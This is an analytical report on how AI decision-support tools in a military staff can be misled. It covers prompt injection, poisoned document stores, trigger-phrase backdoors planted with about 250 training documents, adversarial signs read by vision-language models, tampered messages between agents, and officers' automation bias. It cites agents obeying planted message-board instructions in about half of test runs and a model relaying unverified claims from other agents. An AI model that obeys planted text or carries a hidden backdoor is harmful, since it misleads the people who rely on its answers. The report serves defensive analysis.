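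Success rates depend heavily on the attacker's skill. OpenAI reported that GPT-Red, an AI program it built to attack its own models, found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers. A state with a good automated attacker might therefore do considerably better than the competition's participants. OpenAI also trains models on GPT-Red's attacks and credits this training for Astra's improvement. In OpenAI's internal tests of hidden instructions, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of attacks and Sol resisted 96.23 percent.

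Some defences work outside the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's FIDES, which uses information-flow control: ordinary software tracks which data came from untrusted sources and blocks actions that depend on it. This is a strong defence against a hidden instruction to send a file or delete a message. It helps much less when an officer wants a summary of an enemy's notebook, because the model has to use the untrusted text, and the software can't easily stop that text from influencing the wording of the summary.

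Experts largely agree about how hard prompt injection is to prevent in general. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, writes that preventing it is impossible in the general case, but that defenders are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved.

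### False documents in the store

An attacker can poison a document store with a false document that looks like evidence, without needing the model to obey any instructions. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested this on systems that search many sources and write a report. It used six combinations of models and software and added between zero and five misleading documents.

| Misleading documents added | Average rate of false conclusions |
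|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 59.5% |
| 3 | 61.0% |
| 4 | 60.3% |
| 5 | 58.3% |

No system reached the false conclusion without a misleading document, so the documents caused the errors. A single document was enough to cause nearly all of them. Unlike the majority vote in the five-report calculation, these systems evidently did not weigh evidence by counting documents. An enemy may therefore gain as much from one convincing report as from five.

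A false document can mislead the model only if it reaches the prompt. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), one poisoned rule made up 1.6 percent of the knowledge base, and the system retrieved it for about 85 percent of prompts when no defence was active. When poisoned rules made up 7.7 percent, the average prompt contained 2.65 of them, and adding more made little difference because they already filled most of the places for retrieved rules. The poisoning percentages imply a knowledge base of only about 60 genuine rules, far smaller than a brigade's. The retrieval figures also don't measure how often the poisoned rules misled the model.

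Size alone does not protect a document store, however. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, PoisonedRAG, in which five malicious texts per question produced the attacker's answer 90 to 97 percent of the time, even though the store held millions of documents. The attacker prepared those texts for particular questions. An enemy can't see what the officer types, but an enemy crossing a river can guess that someone on the opposing side will ask where the crossing is.

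*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers defences at three stages: controlling which sources enter the store, filtering the search results before they reach the model, and limiting how much any one document can influence the answer. *RAGSentinel* (2026) points out that filters that examine only the text are at a disadvantage, because the attacker wrote the text to look relevant, fluent and plausible. Its method instead checks whether the retrieved documents agree with one another. This should catch one forged sighting among five reports, but it could also discard a patrol's genuine report of a pontoon bridge if no one else saw the bridge.

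A document store can mislead without containing anything false. *Factual Yet One-Sided* studies documents that are accurate but all support one side, which fact-checking can't catch. It proposes balancing the evidence that reaches the model. At the river, an enemy might drive vehicles up to the ford in daylight and let drones photograph them. Every report would be true, but together they would point to the wrong crossing. Armies have used such feints against human staffs for centuries, and a model that summarises reports by their apparent weight may be no harder to fool.

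### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also act long before a war by planting documents in a model's training data. Researchers used to assume that the attacker needed to control a certain percentage of that data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

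Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents were designed to teach the model a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In this case, the behaviour was writing gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but were no better protected, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of their training text, or about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens.

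The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a trained model to a particular purpose. Souly and colleagues taught a Llama model with 8 billion weights to answer harmful requests whenever the trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect. Without the trigger, the model behaved normally and scored about as well as before on standard tests, so an ordinary acceptance test would not reveal the backdoor.

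For a military staff, the gibberish backdoor would mainly threaten the model's availability. An officer who receives nonsense knows that something is wrong, but an enemy who could get the trigger phrase into the brigade's reports might choose when the model fails. A backdoor that made the model give a plausible but false position for an enemy column, such as the ford instead of the southern bank, would be far more dangerous. Souly and colleagues did not test a backdoor that complex, and they leave open whether it would take more poisoned documents.

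The study tested continued training on clean text as a possible defence, in a related experiment where the trigger made the model switch from English to German. At least 1,700 further training steps slowly weakened the backdoor. The study did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models go through before release, and earlier studies disagree on this. An armed force that fine-tunes a model on its own records can have people inspect a few thousand examples, which isn't possible for the public web pages from which the supplier built the original model.

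### Signs that mislead vision-language models

Vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, can read writing in a picture, so a sign in the landscape can act as a prompt injection. *CHAI* (2025) tested signs carrying short commands on models that chose emergency landing sites for drones, planned manoeuvres for cars and tracked objects from the air. The highest attack success rate was 93 percent. The crafted radio interference in the earlier experiments damaged pictures during transmission, but a sign is in the scene when the camera takes the picture, so the attack reaches the model even over a perfect link.

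CHAI argues that the system has to judge whether a written instruction is appropriate to its situation and mission. It rejects the defence of making the model ignore all writing, because some signs matter, such as those that road workers hold up to direct traffic. In war, a hand-painted board may likewise warn of mines or give the weight limit of a bridge.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a defence that compares text with the rest of the scene. In one driving case, an unprotected model turned right because of an advertisement, while the protected system dismissed the advertisement as irrelevant and drove on. In another, the unprotected model drove ahead despite a "Road Closed" sign. When a drone had to choose a rooftop for an emergency landing, the defence detected people on the roof that the text recommended and picked a safer one. These individual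 cases show that the approach can work, but not how often it does.

The CHAI tests covered decisions that a machine makes immediately. At the river, the more likely target is the software that captions drone photographs. Words painted on the vehicles near the ford could in principle change a caption, which would then enter the store as ordinary text. An officer who read the model's summary without opening the photograph would not see the paint. This is an inference from the driving and landing tests. DARPA's SABER programme, which uses red teams to attack battlefield AI, may eventually provide direct evidence.

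### Altered messages between agents

Some planning tools divide the work among several agents that rely on each other's messages. One might summarise reports, another check fuel and ammunition, and a third draft the plan. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (2025) studies an attacker who intercepts and changes the messages going to one agent. The attacker doesn't alter the agents, so inspecting their software and settings would not reveal the attack. In *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025), the attacker spreads the changes over several rounds of conversation to make them harder to notice. The same paper notes that messages between agents often lack strict checks on who sent them and whether anybody altered them.

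Ordinary cryptography helps against this attack, because if every agent signs its messages, the receiver can detect a change made in transit. The protection ends when the enemy captures a vehicle running one of the agents, because that agent holds valid keys. It also fails if an agent has picked up a false statement from a document, because the agent will sign the statement and pass it on.

The remaining defence is then the receiving agent's own judgement, which varies greatly between models. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in an environment with a message board, where posts urged them to do improper things such as disclosing private information. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 percent of runs and followed the instructions in 52 percent. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 27 percent and zero. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates do not describe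 normal use. The planted messages also came from strangers, and there is more reason to distrust those than an altered message from a partner.

A false claim can spread between agents even when nothing instructs them to repeat it. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 includes a review by another Anthropic model. The review mentions internal reports that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them. Anthropic calls the review broadly reasonable and plans to analyse such multi-agent settings. In a planning tool, an unverified claim about a ford could pass through three agents and reach an officer as a settled fact.

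### Can a closed network keep hostile content out?

The common objection that these attacks belong to the open internet is partly right. People who make it argue that classified networks have vetted users and no public connection, so an outsider can't plant a document or try an attack 200 times. Anthropic says that real attackers usually don't know the system they are targeting, and that repeated attempts increase their risk of detection. An enemy who gets one blind attempt has a chance of success closer to the 0.2 percent for Opus 5 in the benchmark than to the 2.0 percent for 15 attempts.

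However, an intelligence staff's job is to collect information about the enemy, and much of it comes from the enemy. People deliberately bring captured notebooks, intercepted radio messages and foreign news reports into the network, and the vetting covers only those people, not the material.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), a paper on civilian computer security, considers an attacker with no password and no access to the defender's internal network. The attacker sends traffic to a public server, the server records it in a log, and a language model inside the network reads the log to help human analysts. The model cannot run commands or delete anything, but a summary that plays down the intrusion can still delay the response. Intercepted enemy radio traffic could reach a brigade's model in a similar way, with the interception equipment in place of the server.

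Hostile content can also enter through coalition partners and insiders. *Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (2025) warns that when several armed forces develop and use a model together, the effects of one injection could spread through the shared system. An insider with a valid account can add a document to the store, and Souly and colleagues name infiltrated contractors as a possible source of poisoned fine-tuning data. No public research appears to have measured how often attacks through captured documents, coalition partners or insiders succeed on a real military network. Hostile content can almost certainly get into such a network, but how often a model there would act on it is unknown.

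### What a contested network changes

In the earlier calculations, jamming helps a forger because fewer genuine reports remain to contradict the false one. No published experiment seems to have combined jamming with a hostile document, but tests with conflicting texts support part of the argument. *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?* (2025) gave models false texts about questions they could already answer. The models resisted a false text better when they were also given a correct one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) used 200 questions with two correct answers, each supported by one document, and added one to three false documents. Performance fell as the number of false documents increased.

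In both experiments, the balance between true and false texts affected the answer. The effect could be larger at the river, where the model has no relevant knowledge from training. Search software may add to the problem. If it always returns five items and jamming has removed three of the four genuine reports, it will return the forged report, the one remaining genuine report, and three older or less relevant documents.

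A genuine report that gets through may still not alert the officer, because models often don't mention when reports conflict, as in WARBENCH and the civilian tests. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found the same, even after the researchers removed an instruction to answer with only a name.

Isolation also delays updates, which can matter within weeks. Anthropic published its card for Opus 4.8 in late May 2026 and the one for Opus 5 in July. In the coding test without safeguards, 7.03 percent of attack attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 0.56 percent against Opus 5. A unit that missed a comparable update would keep the older weakness. However, a newer model can also be easier to attack. VentureBeat gives a browser attack rate of 5.9 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while the later Mythos 5 had a rate of 29.7 percent in what seems to be the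 same test. A headquarters should therefore test an update against attacks before sending it to units that may lose contact.

It is less clear whether a small local model is easier to attack. Participants in the competition found 95 attacks that worked on Qwen, a model with published weights, but on none of the closed models. The smaller GPT-5.6 variants did worse than Sol in one test and slightly better in the other. Souly and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned documents compromised both small and large models, and the study of misinformation found no clear link between a model's size and its resistance to false facts. A local system is more likely to lack the protection around the model. The commercial probes and classifiers need their own computing power and updates, and a laptop with just enough memory for a quantized model may have no room for them.

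An enemy who captured a computer with the local model and its document store could also test attacks on a copy, unnoticed, until one worked, and then use it. The defender would lose one of its main advantages, and the favourable figures for a single attempt would no longer apply. If the local model has published weights, the enemy can download it and practise without capturing anything, but would still lack the brigade's rules and documents.

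Cutting the link gives some protection, because new hostile content can't arrive over it and a hijacked agent can't use it to send secrets out. But it doesn't remove poisoned items that are already in a store, and *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* notes that these persist from one query to the next. If the notebook page is already there when the jamming starts, the model can retrieve it for every later question about the southern bank, and the reports that would contradict it no longer arrive.

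## Experiments with people: whether users notice that the output has become unreliable

A wrong answer from the model harms the brigade only if somebody acts on it. An officer who reads "the ford" may call the patrol to check before anyone moves. The same officer may distrust a correct answer and send the reserve to the wrong place, so testing the model alone can't show how reliable the decision is. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is the better guide.

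### How wrong advice becomes a wrong decision

When there are two options, the chance of a wrong decision is:

P(wrong decision) = P(advice wrong) × P(accepted if wrong) + P(advice right) × P(rejected if right)

Suppose an officer accepts 70 percent of wrong advice and rejects 5 percent of right advice. These rates are not measurements. If 10 percent of the advice is wrong, the officer decides wrongly in 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 11.5 percent of cases. If jamming and forged reports raise the share of wrong advice to 40 percent and the officer's acceptance and rejection rates stay the same, the share of wrong decisions rises to 0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 31 percent.

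More suspicion does not automatically help, as the table shows.

| Officer's habits | Wrong decisions if 10% of advice is wrong | Wrong decisions if 40% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting: accepts 70% of wrong advice, rejects 5% of right advice | 11.5% | 31% |
| Suspicious: accepts 20% of wrong advice, rejects 40% of right advice | 38% | 32% |
| Follows all advice | 10% | 40% |

The officer who follows all the advice does best when the advice is good. The trusting officer, who checks occasionally, does better only when more than about 14 percent of the advice is wrong, and the suspicious officer does better than the trusting one only above 41 percent. The best level of trust therefore depends on the share of wrong advice, which a jammer can change within minutes and which the officer can't see. The model's wording is a poor guide to how reliable its advice is, since models in WARBENCH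 did not reliably become more cautious when they had too little information.

The formula assumes there are only two crossings. With three, an officer who rejects a wrong answer may still pick another wrong one. The formula also treats a rejection as final, although a real officer can ask for more evidence.

### Identifying aircraft with an unreliable helper

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured how people respond to advice in a simple military task. They surveyed about 9,000 adults from the general public, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's from a few features of its shape.

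Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds. Each participant had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a picture of a partly hidden aircraft, and then gave an answer. In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and participants could change their answer or keep it. The researchers described the team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

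A helper that is wrong half the time in a two-way choice gives no information, as the earlier calculation for forged reports showed. The experiment therefore resembles using a decision aid whose data feed has failed completely but which is still labelled as well tested. Participants knew how much testing the helper had undergone but not how often it was right, and they could catch an error only by relying on what they saw themselves.

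In the practice rounds, the average participant got 2.65 of 5 answers right, or 53 percent, which is hardly better than a coin toss. Participants who got every practice round right later switched their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

With other factors held constant, people with a moderate background in AI switched most often after AI advice, 25 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

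Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points, while the harder rounds raised it by about 3.5 points. This is some evidence that people rely on advice more under pressure, but the harder rounds combined several changes and always came last, so the study can't isolate the effect of having less time.

### West Point cadets and civilians

Soldiers might behave differently from the public. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

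The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which a participant could work out the right answer from the picture. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated that cadets switched to the wrong answer in 8.3 percent of the cases where the AI gave wrong advice, and civilians in 18.2 percent. These rates don't measure the same thing as the 70 percent assumed above. If a participant had already chosen the wrong answer and the AI confirmed it, the study did not count that person as biased, because they did not switch, but the formula counts them as having accepted wrong advice.

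Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, but it is doubtful that distrust was by far the more common fault, as these figures imply. The percentages are shares of all the trials analysed, including those where the advice was wrong. The paper describes the analysis as limited to advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but it seems to include too many trials for that. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so they should have received it about 524 times. The analysis includes 516 trials, although random advice should have contradicted the first answer only about half the time. Many of the apparent rejections may therefore be trials in which the cadet was right from the start and the AI agreed.

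The cadets paid more attention than the civilians to how the helper was described. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians' rates were almost identical at 11.7 and 11.4 percent. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be in ordinary life because tested systems tend to be better. But in this experiment the description gave no information about the helper's quality, and it might not on a contested network either. A tool that passed every test in garrison is still certified when jamming cuts off its reports, so an officer who trusts certification could rely on it too much.

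The researchers say they cannot prove that the cadets' training, which includes courses on working with AI, explains the difference. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77 percent in the practice rounds against the civilians' 52 percent. The statistical analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill.

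### Why reading a summary is harder

Participants in the aircraft task saw the evidence themselves and committed to an answer before the advice appeared. A staff officer often lacks both advantages. An officer who asks the model which crossing the enemy is using may have read none of the reports, and so have no opinion to compare with the model's answer. Officers could therefore rely on the model considerably more than participants relied on the advice in these experiments.

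The task also tested only errors of commission, in which somebody acts on bad advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that it did not test errors of omission, in which somebody fails to act because the system gave no alert. A lost report would cause an error of omission. If the patrol's sighting never arrives, no recommendation about the southern bank appears, and the officer has nothing to accept or reject. In the rounds without advice, participants read that their team was unable to reach them, which resembles a dead radio link. But they could not change their answers in those rounds, so the experiment does not show how people adapt when a helper they have relied on stops responding.

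A recommendation of "friendly" or "enemy" is also much simpler than a paragraph with reasons. Schaefer, Tomaselli and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Risks, Challenges, and Potential Opportunities With GenAI* that generative tools' polished look and ease of use distort people's trust in them, because users mistake being able to use a tool for understanding how it works. Most of these researchers work for the US Army's research laboratory or its AI centre, but they offer no experiment to support the claim. The aircraft studies cannot settle it either, because the helper in them wrote no prose.

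### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has run a series of experiments closer to real staff work. In the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, software teams have about two weeks to build planning tools. Serving battle managers (the officers who direct aircraft during an operation) then try the tools in a simulated conflict. A larger event in May 2026, called MASH, combined tools from the first three DASH experiments.

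| Experiment | Task | Speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, spring 2025 | Decide what could be done about a target | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Machine errors "on par with human error" |
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | Match aircraft and weapons to targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds; people made 3 in 16 minutes | Some plans would not have worked |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Draft a full course of action | Under a minute; people took about 19 minutes | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people |
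| MASH, May 2026 | All three combined | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one captain's account | No figures published |

The DASH-1 results come from an official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). The battle managers worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. Practice could explain part of the sevenfold improvement but is unlikely to explain all of it. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the people did on their own.

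Major General Robert Claude said the AI's plans in DASH-2 "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that chose an infrared-guided weapon for a cloudy day. An officer could easily miss such an error, because each part of the plan looks normal and only the combination is wrong. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, however, says the software was as accurate as people. Both accounts may be correct, since more than half of the plans people drew up by hand in the later DASH-3 experiment were not viable.

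The impressive 97 percent figure for DASH-3 describes the best of the tools that seven teams built, and the Air Force has not published an average. The simulation also largely left out weather, which had caused the software to make errors in DASH-2. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that staff added weather effects such as airfield closures by hand. The organisers saw no hallucinations, which Breaking Defense (2026) called a stark contrast to the subtle errors of earlier tests, but the different task and simplified weather may explain some of that contrast. It is also unclear how many of the tools used language models.

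For MASH, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes airmen and Space Force personnel acting as expert evaluators, looking for flaws in the software's reasoning while the developers sat behind them. This role involves much more scrutiny than an ordinary user's. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the data were still being analysed.

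### Would the battle managers have caught the bad plans?

DASH measured how often the software's plans were viable, which is P(advice right) in the formula. The published results do not include how many bad plans the operators accepted or how many good ones they rejected. Elizabeth Frost, the Air Force psychologist who led MASH, predicted in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools* that people and machines together would outperform either alone. Under the formula, that would not always be true. If 3 percent of the plans are bad, the trusting officer from the earlier example would get about 7 percent of decisions wrong, compared with 3 percent from accepting every plan. This comparison is too harsh on the officer, because rejecting a good plan does less harm when nine others are on the screen, but it still shows why a staff might stop checking a tool that is nearly always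 right.

The volume of output makes checking harder. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution could check 60 in that hour. The software took 8 seconds to write ten plans, while people took 16 minutes to write three. Reviewing the ten plans at the same rate would take ten minutes, which is most of the time the software saved.

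Operators in DASH-3 also came to trust the tools more as the event went on. One lieutenant, sceptical at first, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and that this had increased her trust. It seems reasonable that operators grew to trust tools that were working well, but nobody then cut a data feed or inserted a false report to test whether that trust would fall.

| Experiments | Participants | What the researchers degraded | What participants knew about the advice |
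|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | About 9,000 civilian adults | The participant's view of the aircraft; half of the advice was wrong | How much testing the helper had undergone |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | The same | The same |
| DASH and MASH | Serving US personnel, joined by Canadians in DASH-1 and by Canadians and Britons in DASH-3 | The published accounts mention no jamming, missing reports or false data | They could question the developers |

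### Too much trust after a failure, too little before one

Good performance in peacetime may leave users less prepared for jamming. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A staff that has used a model for months over a dependable network is used to consistently high accuracy. If the share of wrong answers then jumps from 3 to 40 percent, officers who have stopped checking will be wrong 40 percent of the time until something alerts them.

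This kind of trust can be built into an organisation's routines. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 in which faults in the tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to three deaths. The crews' standard practice was to leave the system on its automatic settings. Kahn and colleagues point out that such a case need not involve automation bias. A soldier with good judgement may still follow a system if procedures call for more trust in it than its accuracy warrants.

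Distrust of a system can be just as deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it and shot the aircraft down. The War Zone reports a milder case, in which a pilot testing an AI assistant for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA switched it off before it could help because he was convinced that it would endanger him.

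Jamming could cause this second problem too. Suppose the model twice names the wrong crossing because reports are missing, and the staff stops using it. When the link returns, the model may again be right nine times out of ten, but the staff has no more direct evidence of the recovery than it had of the failure. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which distrust grew after people saw a normally reliable system fail. It is unknown how long such distrust lasts on a military staff.

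### Training, stated confidence and checks

Some indirect evidence suggests that training helps. The cadets switched to wrong answers less often, and Horowitz and Kahn found that among civilians who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI made better switches. When participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse, about half of the switches were improvements among those with little background in AI, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most. But people who know more about AI differ from others in many ways, and neither study gave training to a randomly chosen group. Schaefer and colleagues recommend rehearsing with simulated scenarios, including rare ones, so that operators learn how far to trust a tool. These exercises could include a failed feed, which would give a staff the varied experience that Lyell and Coiera's review associates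 with fewer errors.

Telling people how reliable the helper was supposed to be had a small effect on the public and a larger one on the cadets. This was the closest the experiments came to testing displayed confidence, and the description was fixed. A percentage that fell whenever reports went missing would be more useful, but only if it reflected the true error rate. The cadets' results suggest that if the model still displayed 90 percent after losing its newest reports, the people who pay most attention to such signals might be misled the most.

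Longer explanations may not help users notice errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make users think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. A fluent explanation might therefore reassure an officer without helping them find the error.

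In the aircraft task, everyone had to answer before seeing the advice, which is the kind of check the review favours. Every group did this, so the experiments cannot show how much it helped. A brigade could do the same by having the officer open the newest two or three reports and name a crossing before reading the model's answer. This would take a few minutes, which is too long for a staff handling hundreds of questions but reasonable before the commander moves a reserve. It would not reveal the patrol's missing report, but the officer would see that the latest sighting came from 04:10.

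## Field evidence: incidents, exercises and red-team tests

In the experiments with people, nobody cut a data feed or planted a false report partway through. An enemy may do both in war, and some exercises simulate this. Field accounts are therefore closer to the brigade's situation than laboratory tests are, but less exact. They usually record whether a link or program kept working, and seldom how many of the program's answers were right.

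### Attacks on links and headquarters in Ukraine

According to the CSIS paper *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, Russian forces have blanketed areas with GPS jamming, which disrupts the navigation of drones and precision munitions. The jamming also affects the information a staff receives. A drone without a reliable position can still send a sharp picture of six vehicles beside a river, but the picture alone may not show which crossing they are near.

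Radio signals also reveal where a unit is. CSIS cites Ukrainian strikes on Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka, in southern Ukraine, as evidence of how quickly an enemy can find and destroy a command post that reveals its position. Commanders who fear such a strike may switch off their radios, and a model then stops receiving their reports, as it would under jamming.

How much a model adds to this danger depends on what the staff sends it. A typed question to a distant data centre adds only milliseconds of transmission, although radios also exchange signals just to keep a connection open. Sending a steady stream of images exposes the brigade far more.

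CSIS argues that edge AI, meaning models that run on or near the sensors, can reduce these weaknesses. For example, a drone could caption its own photograph and transmit only the caption. This would greatly shorten the transmission, but the brigade would have no photograph to check the caption against.

### How a false position could reach the staff officer

The river example illustrates how spoofed navigation signals might change a model's answer. It is based on how such systems work, not on a recorded incident.

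Suppose a spoofer makes a drone over a ford calculate that it is over a road bridge. At 04:10 the drone photographs six vehicles and stamps the picture with the bridge's coordinates. Mapping software converts the coordinates into a place name, and the caption in the document store reads "six vehicles, road bridge". The location now looks like something the drone saw, although it came from the false coordinates.

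When the officer asks which crossing the enemy is using, the search program selects the caption because it names a crossing. It may also select the ground sensor's record, which shows no traffic at the bridge since midnight, and the patrol's report from the south. A careful answer would point out that the sensor contradicts the photograph, but in WARBENCH and the civilian tests, models often followed one source without mentioning the other. If jamming has also blocked the patrol's report, the answer may be "the road bridge", supported by a genuine photograph with a correct time and a valid signature.

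The officer could catch this error by opening the photograph, which shows no bridge. Ordinary software could sometimes catch it earlier. If the drone's reported position jumps the 6 kilometres between the two crossings in ten seconds, the implied speed is 2,160 km/h, which is impossible for a small drone. A patient spoofer could avoid detection this way by shifting the position at 5 metres per second, which would take 20 minutes. In either case, the language model receives only the caption unless the designers pass on a warning about the position.

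Jamming can cause a similar error without a false signal. A drone flying at 60 km/h may be 3 km from its stated location three minutes after losing GPS if its software reuses the last good position. Ship-tracking data, which Maven also uses, have the same weakness because ships usually get the positions they broadcast from satellite navigation.

### The September 2025 memo on the Army's command system

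An enemy inside the network can change information without interfering with a radio signal. The US Army found serious weaknesses of this kind in an early prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), the system it later tested at Fort Irwin. In a memo of 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, advised treating the platform as "very high risk" because an adversary could gain lasting access without detection. BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) describes the main findings. These findings concern the platform as a whole, so the right-hand column of the table is an inference about what they could mean for a language model that used the platform's data.

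| Weakness in the prototype | Possible effect on decision support |
|---|---|
| Any authorised user could open every application and all data | One stolen account could expose all the reports on which the model relies |
| The system kept no record of what users did | Investigators could not trace who had misused a report |
| Outside companies' applications ran without an Army security assessment | A compromised application could supply false data to the model |

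One application had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three others had more than 200 possible flaws each, but the Army had not yet assessed them, and many flaws flagged by scanning software turn out to be harmless. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that Chiulli also saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

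The first two weaknesses would also make prompt injection easier. An intruder with lasting, undetected access could read the brigade's documents, see how the staff words its questions and retry failed attacks, much like an enemy with a captured copy of the system.

Anduril, which leads the team building the prototype, replied that the memo was an "outdated snapshot" and that normal development had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir, one of its partners, said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. That is consistent with the memo, whose detailed counts covered applications from outside companies. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said that his staff had helped the developer rank the vulnerabilities by urgency and put protections in place (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*).

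Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’* summarises Garciga as saying that the developers resolved most problems within days or weeks, while one application still needed work. The Army held its next test, Ivy Sting, without delay on 15 September, ten days after the memo, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*. This shows that the Army was willing to proceed, but not that the flaws had been fixed. All the assurances came from the Army and its contractors.

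By the summer of 2026, the Army had a fuller process for checking software. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors in the system. Joe Welch, who oversees the modernisation programme, said each goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before soldiers use it in operations. Army Cyber Command has also assessed the system's defences during testing. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether an intruder had compromised it.

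These measures address the memo's concern about unassessed software, but they do much less against hostile content. A code scan examines programs, so it would not cover the enemy's notebook in the earlier example, which is a document. Automatic isolation also has a drawback. If the suspect application supplies the captions for drone photographs, isolating it stops new captions from reaching the store, and a language model may keep answering from the data that remains.

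### Testing the same system with poor connections

NGC2 has four layers. The transport layer consists of radios and satellite links, including some that resist jamming. The infrastructure layer stores and processes data, with or without a connection to the cloud. The data layer gives the applications a common source of information, and the application layer contains the tools soldiers use. Jamming disrupts the transport layer, but how much it degrades a model's answer depends on what the data layer does when updates stop.

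The Army has tested its network links more than it has tested how generative models perform when those links are degraded. *Army Modernization* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, summarises the Army's evaluation of an Ivy Sting test in January and February 2026. The evaluators noted progress in the AI applications and called the transport layer resilient and effective, but added that the test had not stressed it to its full capacity. They deferred testing the data layer and the cloud under simulated DDIL conditions, as well as a closer review of the system's vulnerabilities.

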